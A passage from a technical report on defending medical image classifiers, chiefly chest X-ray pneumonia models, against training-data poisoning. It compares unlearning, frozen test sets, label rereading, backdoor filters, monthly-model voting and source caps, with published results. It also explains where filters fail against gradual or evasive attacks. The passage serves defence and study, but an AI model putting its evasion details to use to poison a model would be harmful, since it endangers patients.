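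Shan and colleagues assume that the investigator has the model, its training process and all of its training data. A developer who retrains every month and overwrites the old data could not use their tool on last year's model. Even when the data is available, the tool identifies only the poisoned samples. Finding the person or supplier behind them requires provenance records.

### Removing the damage without retraining

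Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model with a fraction of the computation that retraining needs. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews. They gave each method every poisoned sample and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training, but none consistently matched retraining.

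One of their attacks aimed to make an image classifier worse overall by poisoning 750 of its 50,000 training images:

| Repair | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Retrain without the poisoned images | 89.2% |
| Train further on the remaining clean images | 87.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy of the model | 85.5% |
| Train only the last layers further | 71.2% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.9% |
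| Reverse the training on the poisoned images | 10.0%, the same as guessing |

Further training on clean images almost repaired the model in this test, but it typically failed against attacks on particular images, even though overall accuracy remained good. This is worrying because a hospital could conclude from the scores that the repair had worked. The authors suggest that the repair fails because poisoned samples move a model further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that clean samples do little to reverse. They supported both ideas with experiments on simpler models.

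Their image attacks left the labels correct, so the results may not apply to label flipping, where the evidence is more encouraging. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that its method recovered much of the accuracy a CIFAR-10 model had lost to flipped labels, even with half of the samples poisoned. But *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that success varied with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer maintain accuracy when the number of poisoned samples rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Neither result shows whether the FNR of a small subgroup would recover.

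These tests also assume that the developer has found all the poison, which is unlikely after a slow attack. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) examines what happens when the developer has found only part of it. With 1% of the training data manipulated, even retraining failed to remove the harm when the developer had deleted 80% of the manipulated samples. But one unlearning method removed a backdoor when given only a tenth of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved on that method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

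Partial cleaning should work better against the insider's label flips than against a backdoor. If the developer trains on the last 12 months of data and corrects 288 of the 360 flipped labels, the remaining 72 make up 4% of the subgroup's pneumonia cases. By the earlier calculation, the model would then score a clear pneumonia at about 0.96, compared with 0.80 without the corrections. A backdoor may need only a few dozen samples, and clean images do little to counteract it, so it could survive if the developer missed a fifth of the poisoned samples.

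For most chest X-ray models, there is little reason to risk unlearning instead of retraining. Kulkarni and colleagues did more than 500 training runs for one paper, so a hospital can probably manage a few more. Unlearning is more relevant when retraining is impossible, for example because the developer updated the model continually and didn't keep the old data.

### Old versions and deleted patients

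Versioning works best if nobody deletes anything, but patients may have a right to get their data removed. Pawelczyk and colleagues name the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the laws behind the demand for unlearning. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only database "where feasible" and says an organisation may need to delete older material, but doesn't explain how to do both.

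One solution is to delete the image, report and label from every version and leave a signed note in the ledger that records the date of the deletion and who approved it. The developer can still verify all the other records, because each has its own hash. But a leftover hash can reveal deleted data. If it covers only a label and an age, someone could hash every possible combination and find the match. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this, as long as the hospital deletes the number along with the record.

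Deletions make old versions less useful as evidence. Retraining on a version with missing records won't exactly reproduce the original model, although a few missing patients among 320,000 X-rays should make little difference. More seriously, an insider could have false records deleted before anyone examines them. A second person should therefore approve each deletion, and an unusual number of deletions in one subgroup deserves the same attention as an unusual number of edits.

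The patient's data has also influenced every model trained on it, including the old ones that the hospital keeps for a rollback. Unlearning may not remove that influence either. In *The Unseen Threat* (2026), models that had unlearned certain samples still recognised slightly altered versions of them more often than retrained models did. It is more reliable to leave the patient out of the next retraining and limit how long the hospital keeps old models.

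That limit shouldn't be too short. Abtahi and colleagues guess that detection would take 6 to 12 months, so a hospital that kept only a year of versions might have no clean one left by the time it discovered an attack. They also argue that GDPR and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, can make poisoning harder to find, because these laws may restrict audits that compare patients or combine data from several hospitals.

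Deleting a patient's record and checking a suspicious label against the original report both require the key that links anonymous records to patients. A hospital that destroys this key to protect privacy can no longer do either.

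## Which other checks cover the gaps?

Label counts can reveal false labels in a subgroup, and stored versions can show who changed a record, but neither exposes a backdoor that a model has already learned. A hospital can also test every new model on a fixed set of trusted cases, have radiologists recheck a sample of labels, run software that searches for poisoned images, or combine models trained on data from different months. The fixed test set and the label rechecks are the best protection against an insider who flips labels. Backdoors are harder to rule out, and researchers have tried few of these checks on poisoned chest X-rays.

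### A test set that never changes

A frozen test set is a collection of X-rays that the developer never trains on and never adds to from the routine intake. The developer tests each new model on the same X-rays, so its results can be compared with those of earlier models.

The labels should come from several radiologists who read each X-ray without seeing the report, the stored label or any software output, and a senior colleague should settle disagreements. Routine reports should not be used as the source because an insider may have edited them or a poisoned model may have influenced them. Neither the radiologists nor the senior colleague should be able to edit the training labels.

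Kulkarni and colleagues come closest to testing this check on chest X-rays. Using clean test labels, they found that the poisoned model missed more pneumonia cases among patients under 20. Their validation set was also poisoned, so a developer who relied on it would have judged the model against false labels.

The number of sick patients in the subgroup limits how precisely a frozen test set can measure the model's FNR. With 100 pneumonia cases and an FNR of 25%, the formula used for the share of pneumonia labels gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 16.5% to 33.5%. The model might therefore miss anywhere from one in six sick patients to one in three. Halving the margin of error takes 400 cases.

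Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old model misses 25 of the 100 cases and the new one misses 35. If the developer tested them on different groups of 100 patients, the gap would be only about 1.6 standard errors. With the same 100 patients, the developer can count those on whom the models differ. If the new model misses 12 that the old one caught and catches 2 that the old one missed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

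Most of the work is reading the X-rays. In the running example, 15% of young patients have pneumonia, so finding 100 cases means reading about 670 X-rays. Three radiologists who each spend a minute on every image would need 33 hours between them. At CheXpert's pneumonia rate of 2.4%, they would need over 200 hours. The developer could save time by having them read only X-rays whose reports mention pneumonia, but then the test set would leave out cases that the original radiologists overlooked.

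A frozen test set also goes out of date. After a few years it contains no images from the newest scanners, so it can't reveal a fault that affects only those images. A developer can label a new test set each year and keep reporting results on the older ones separately to preserve a fixed point of comparison.

Even a large, current test set will miss a backdoor if none of its images contain the trigger. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, poisoned 1% of the PneumoniaMNIST thumbnails. The trigger worked almost every time, yet the poisoned models classified 86.9% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 86.6% for clean models.

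### Reading a sample of labels again

If a new model does worse on the frozen test set, someone has to find out whether the training labels are to blame. The simplest way is to have a radiologist reread some of the training X-rays without seeing the stored labels.

In the running example, 880 X-rays of patients under 20 receive a "no finding" label each month, and 30 of those labels are the insider's. A random sample of 100 of these X-rays has a 97% chance of including at least one of the insider's labels. If the hospital instead samples 100 "no finding" X-rays from patients of all ages, the chance is 30%.

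One wrong label proves little because honest mistakes are common, so the hospital should compare error rates in young and older patients. If the 75 honest misses a month assumed earlier are spread evenly over all ages, a monthly sample of 100 young patients would contain about 4.3 wrong labels, and a sample of 100 older patients about 0.9. After three months the totals would be around 13 and 3, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. Reading the 200 X-rays each month takes a little over three hours at a minute each.

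This assumes that the second reader recognises every pneumonia, but they will probably miss some faint ones. Two readers per image would make the result more reliable and double the cost. Larger checks are feasible, since 18 radiologists read 30,000 NIH images for the RSNA dataset, though they were not looking for poisoning.

Rereading can catch some backdoors too. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) point out in *SPECTRE* that in many backdoor attacks, a person who sees an image with its label can easily tell that the label is wrong. Later attackers avoided this by keeping the labels plausible. The person also has to come across a poisoned image. If 250 of a million images are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has only a 7% chance of containing at least one.

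### Software that searches for poisoned images

Filters can examine every training image, but most filters look for traces of a trigger. They usually start with a model trained on the suspect data. They record the model's activations (the numbers that one of its inner layers produces) for each image, then compare the activations of images with the same label.

For each label, activation clustering splits the images into two groups according to the network's activations. If someone has added a trigger to healthy X-rays and labelled them as pneumonia, the network may classify them by the trigger and the real cases by the cloudy lung. The poisoned images then form a separate group, and the method flags the smaller group.

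Spectral signatures, a related method, finds the direction *v* in which the activations for one label vary most. Each image gets a score based on how far its activations *a* are from the average *ā* in that direction:

score = ((*a* − *ā*) · *v*)²

The developer removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that this often removed every poisoned image and that the retrained models misclassified images with the trigger at a rate within 1% of a clean model's.

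The filter fails if clean images vary more in some other direction than the one that separates them from the poisoned images. Suppose 5,000 clean images have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and 125 poisoned images are 4 units away from them in direction B. The total variance is 100 along A and about 1.4 along B, so the filter scores the images along A, where the poisoned ones look normal.

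SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues, first rescales the activations so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, the variance is then 1 along A and 1.4 along B, so the poisoned images stand out. But the filter has to use a mixture of clean and poisoned images to estimate how the clean ones vary. An ordinary estimate would make the variance after rescaling 1 in both directions, and nothing would stand out, so SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which limit the influence of outliers.

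Hayase and colleagues tested a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each label. With 125 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 63% of test images with the trigger. The spectral filter failed with 64 to 256 poisoned images, and it made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images instead. The filter worked with 512 or more. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number they tried, but it needs an estimate of how many images are poisoned, and it discards 1.5 times that many images.

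The newest results on chest X-rays come from Tamang's preprint:

| Training data | Poisoned share | Backdoor success | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.99 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.94 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.81 |
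| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.55 |

The X-ray results looked excellent in a limited test, where the images were thumbnails of 28 by 28 pixels and the attack used one simple trigger without trying to evade the filters. The AUROC also overstates how well the spectral filter worked. In one run with 5% poisoning, its AUROC was 0.94, but only 73 of the 235 images it ranked as most suspicious were poisoned.

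Clustering probably failed on CIFAR-10 because Tamang flagged the smaller of two groups only if it contained at most 35% of the images with that label. This limit was a safeguard against flagging clean images, since splitting images into two groups always produces a smaller group, even in clean data. At 10% poisoning, half of the images with the attacker's label were poisoned, and the filter flagged nothing. This is a concern for rare diseases, where a modest number of poisoned images can make up a large share of the positive cases. It is unknown why the spectral filter failed in the same test.

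Clustering can also raise false alarms. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged at least 3% of the images, and in the other three it flagged none. In an archive of 320,000 X-rays, 3% would be 9,600 images to review. Clustering raised no false alarms on clean PneumoniaMNIST data.

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found, using everyday photographs, that filters do worse when some labels are much more common than others. In its CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker moved images from rare classes into a common one, much like moving pneumonia X-rays into "no finding". When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, spectral signatures found 55.6% of the poisoned images in a simple backdoor attack and clustering found 56.1%. At a ratio of 100 to 1, they found 29.7% and 39.2%. CheXpert has about 40 X-rays without a positive pneumonia label for every one with it, and the NIH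 dataset has about 80.

Their own filter, RPP, examines each image separately. It adds random noise to the image several times and measures how much the model's probabilities change. Noise usually makes little difference when a trigger controls the model's answer, so RPP flags images whose probabilities are unusually stable. At 100 to 1, it found between 52% and 100% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack. It also flagged between 3.4% and 24.9% of the clean images, equivalent to at least 10,000 X-rays in the archive of 320,000.

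That result is puzzling because, in theory, RPP's false alarm rate should be at most about 6% at the settings Lin and colleagues used. One possible reason is that RPP sets its alarm threshold using clean images the model hasn't seen, then applies it to images the model was trained on. A model may give more stable scores to its training images, which would make clean ones look poisoned.

Abtahi and colleagues recommend spectral signatures, together with input validation, as the main defence in their pneumonia scenario. The experiments give little support for this, since the spectral filter did poorly even with 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, and the scenario has only 250 to 300 among a million. SPECTRE might do better, but Tamang left it for future work and Lin and colleagues did not include it, so there is no recent result for it.

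None of these filters was built to detect label flipping without a trigger. An X-ray that shows obvious pneumonia but is labeled "no finding" might still stand out, because its activations resemble those of other pneumonia images, but an accidental labeling error would stand out for the same reason.

A hospital should run a filter on the whole archive, not only on the latest intake batch. If an attacker adds a few poisoned images a month, each batch may contain too few to form a group. In the archive they are all together, so it makes no difference how slowly they arrived.

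A developer who uses continual learning has no such archive to search unless they keep old data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) builds on SPECTRE to protect federated models that never stop training. Another version of the paper, *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, describes a second "shadow" model that the server trains from scratch each round, using only data from participants who pass the filter. The server stops this training early, before the shadow model has had time to learn a backdoor. In a simplified case, the paper proves that filtering without whitening, or with ordinary statistics instead of robust ones, would not reduce the share of poisoned data.

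### Is it a backdoor or an ordinary feature?

Better filters may never solve the problem completely. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature.

In one example using ImageNet photographs, researchers pasted hats onto some of the training photos of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to another picture then made the model more likely to label it "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and the label is true, so it is unclear why a filter should reject it. In a second example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a normally trained model label it "tennis ball".

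*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for backdoors in models trained on clean data, including publicly downloadable ones, and reports naturally occurring counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor.

Every filter therefore relies on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the one they make:

| The defence assumes that | It can fail when |
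|---|---|
| Poisoned images stand apart in the network's activations | An attacker who knows the defence makes them blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The trigger breaks that rule but is still hard to notice |
| Poisoned images do not help the model with clean images | The labels on the poisoned images are correct |
| Features shared by many clean images are enough for good accuracy | The model also needs features that few images contain |

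The last assumption is a poor fit for medicine, where some diseases appear in only a handful of training images.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose another assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output, such as its confidence in the label, on images with a given feature when *k* training images have that feature. Its strength is the effect of adding one more:

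strength = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, so a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first. Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. For one illustration on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, although their filter uses an approximation that needs less computation.

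Chest X-rays can contain natural backdoors too. If a portable machine burns a mark into its images, and staff use it mostly for patients too ill to stand, a model could learn to associate the mark with disease although nobody tampered with the data. A filter that flagged the mark would have found a real fault, because the mark might cause the model to classify a healthy patient as sick. But the images alone would not show whether anyone had planted the association. To find out, the hospital needs the records of where the images came from and who changed them.

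The argument applies less to false labels, because a radiologist who rereads the X-ray can use knowledge from outside the dataset to recognize pneumonia in an image labelled "no finding".

### Letting models from different months vote

A developer can also limit the harm from poisoned data without detecting it. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes training a separate model on each period's data and deciding each prediction by a vote among the most recent models. A brief attack can corrupt only a few of those models, however many records it poisons.

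They measure an attack in time instead of samples:

- earliness = last month of data collection − first poisoned month + 1
- duration = last poisoned month − first poisoned month + 1

If the data runs to December and an attacker poisons records from March to June, the earliness is 10 months and the duration is 4.

Suppose 24 models, each trained on a different month's data, vote on a patient's X-ray. A tie counts as "no finding", so pneumonia needs at least 13 votes. The 20 oldest models vote for pneumonia and the 4 newest vote for "no finding", so the answer is pneumonia.

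- An attack with a *duration* of up to 7 months could have changed at most 7 of the 20 pneumonia votes, which leaves 13. An attack of 8 months could have left 12, and a tie.
- An attack with an *earliness* of up to 11 months could have affected only the 11 newest models. The other 13 all vote for pneumonia, so the answer is safe.

The developer can do this calculation for every patient. It is valid even if the data is already poisoned, because it guarantees that no attack shorter than the limit could have changed the answer. If each model is trained on three months of data instead of one, a month of poisoning affects three models, and the duration guarantee in this example falls from 7 months to 5.

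Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between 2012 and 2017. The models sorted each headline into one of 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, the vote was provably safe for a sizable share of headlines against attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months, or that started up to 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection. Voting lowered accuracy only slightly, but a single model trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time.

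This guarantee does not cover the running example. A year of tampering affects 12 of the 24 monthly models, and even a unanimous vote could be guaranteed only against 11 months. The method therefore works best against a large, sudden attack and worst against a long, gradual one. The attack may still fail without the guarantee, because with 20% of the young patients' pneumonia labels flipped, the affected models would still recognise the clearer cases.

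A hospital faces two other problems. The proof holds only if attackers cannot choose the dates on their poisoned records. An insider who edits labels from three years ago can affect old voters as well as new ones, unless the developer locks each month's labels or counts an edited record as new. Accuracy may also fall more than it did with headlines. News changes so quickly that training on the latest month alone gave the best average accuracy. But pneumonia looks much the same from year to year, so a model trained on 10,000 X-rays will probably do worse than one trained on 320,000.

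The extra computation is modest. The developer trains one new model a month and reuses the others, but has to run up to 24 models on each X-ray. The models can share most of their layers, which reduces the computation per X-ray. Wang and Feizi did not test the method on medical images.

### Comparing versions and vendors

Abtahi and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models as an alarm. Their framework, MEDLEY, runs several different models on the same case and shows where their answers differ rather than merging them into one. For the pneumonia scenario, they would compare the current version of the model with the previous two and with models from other vendors. Radiologists would review the cases where the current version disagrees with the older ones about particular groups of patients.

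Poisoning in one vendor's data should affect only that vendor's model, unless several vendors trained on the same public dataset. A hospital could therefore look for poisoning by comparing the outputs of different vendors' models. Because models often disagree anyway, the hospital would first measure the normal rate of disagreement and then look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in one age group.

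Comparing only the latest three versions is a poor way to catch gradual poisoning. Suppose the developer retrains every month on the last 12 months of data. After a year of tampering, 20% of the young patients' pneumonia labels are false in the current version's training data, up from 16.7% two versions earlier. With a threshold of 0.5 and the simple model used before, the results of these two versions differ only for pneumonia cases that a clean model would score between 0.600 and 0.625. The current version's results differ from a clean model's for all cases between 0.500 and 0.625, a range five times as wide. Two months later, 20% of the labels are false for all three of the latest versions, so the difference between them disappears. The hospital should therefore keep a much older model in the comparison, even though its results will also differ for harmless reasons.

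Abtahi and colleagues list MEDLEY's validation status as "unvalidated". They have not measured its running costs, how many alerts it would raise or what share would be false, and they say it needs prospective testing before anyone relies on it. It may be a sensible experiment for a hospital that already pays for two products, but it does not yet justify skipping other checks.

### Limits on each source

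A developer can cap how much any one hospital, labelling contractor or staff account contributes to the training data. If a source supplies at most 5% of the X-rays in a subgroup, it can falsify at most 5% of that subgroup's labels, however fast or slowly it works. Kloft and Laskov's limit of ν/(1 − ν) also assumes a cap on the attacker's share of the data.

The cap has to apply within each subgroup. Suppose a hospital with a children's ward supplies 4.5% of all X-rays but 400 of the 1,000 from patients under 20. A 5% cap on its share of all X-rays would never take effect. A 5% cap on its share of the under-20 X-rays would, but the developer could then keep only about 32 of the 400, shrinking a group that is already small. The developer would do better to keep the images and reread more of that hospital's labels.

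The cap on each source should count X-rays, not pneumonia labels, because an insider who changes a pneumonia label to "no finding" lowers the pneumonia count. The cap works best when sources are hard to fake. Wang and Feizi note that one attacker can pose as several users. This is easier to do with accounts than with hospitals.

Caps offer much less protection from backdoors, which may need only a few dozen or a few hundred images. None of the experiments described here tested caps on chest X-rays.

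### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components. AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. The EU has postponed these requirements. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI.

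The article does not prescribe a test. Abtahi and colleagues criticise the Act for not specifically requiring adversarial testing, and they make a similar complaint about the FDA, whose rules they see as focused on drift.

The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model for the whole device system, including risks from suppliers and updates. Those risks would include poisoned training data. A January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the threats to consider. FDA guidance is not binding, and neither document specifies how much poisoning a model must withstand.

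### Which check covers which attack

The table compares these checks with the label counts and dataset versions discussed earlier. In it, "backdoor" means a trigger plus a changed label, and "altered image" means a changed training image with a correct label.

| Check | Label flipping, abrupt | Label flipping, gradual | Backdoor, abrupt | Backdoor, gradual | Altered image, abrupt | Altered image, gradual |
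|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label counts by subgroup | Strong | Good after some months | Only if many labels change | Weak | None | None |
| Hashes and diffs | Only changes after registration | Only changes after registration | Only changes after registration | Only changes after registration | Only changes after registration | Only changes after registration |
| Frozen test set, by subgroup | Strong | Good once the damage is large enough | None without the trigger | None without the trigger | Weak if the attack has a narrow target | Weak if the attack has a narrow target |
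| Filters for poisoned images | Untested | Untested | Good for simple triggers | Good for simple triggers, on the whole archive | Mixed | Mixed, on the whole archive |
| Vote of monthly models | Strong | Only short campaigns | Strong | Only short campaigns | Strong | Only short campaigns |
| Comparison of model versions | Plausible, unvalidated | Needs a much older version | Only if the trigger appears in use | Only if the trigger appears in use | Weak | Weak |
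| Cap on each source | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Second reading of a sample | Strong | Strong in the right subgroup | Depends on the number poisoned | Depends on the number poisoned | None | None |

(The ratings are judgements based on how each check works and on the experiments above, most of which did not use chest X-rays.)
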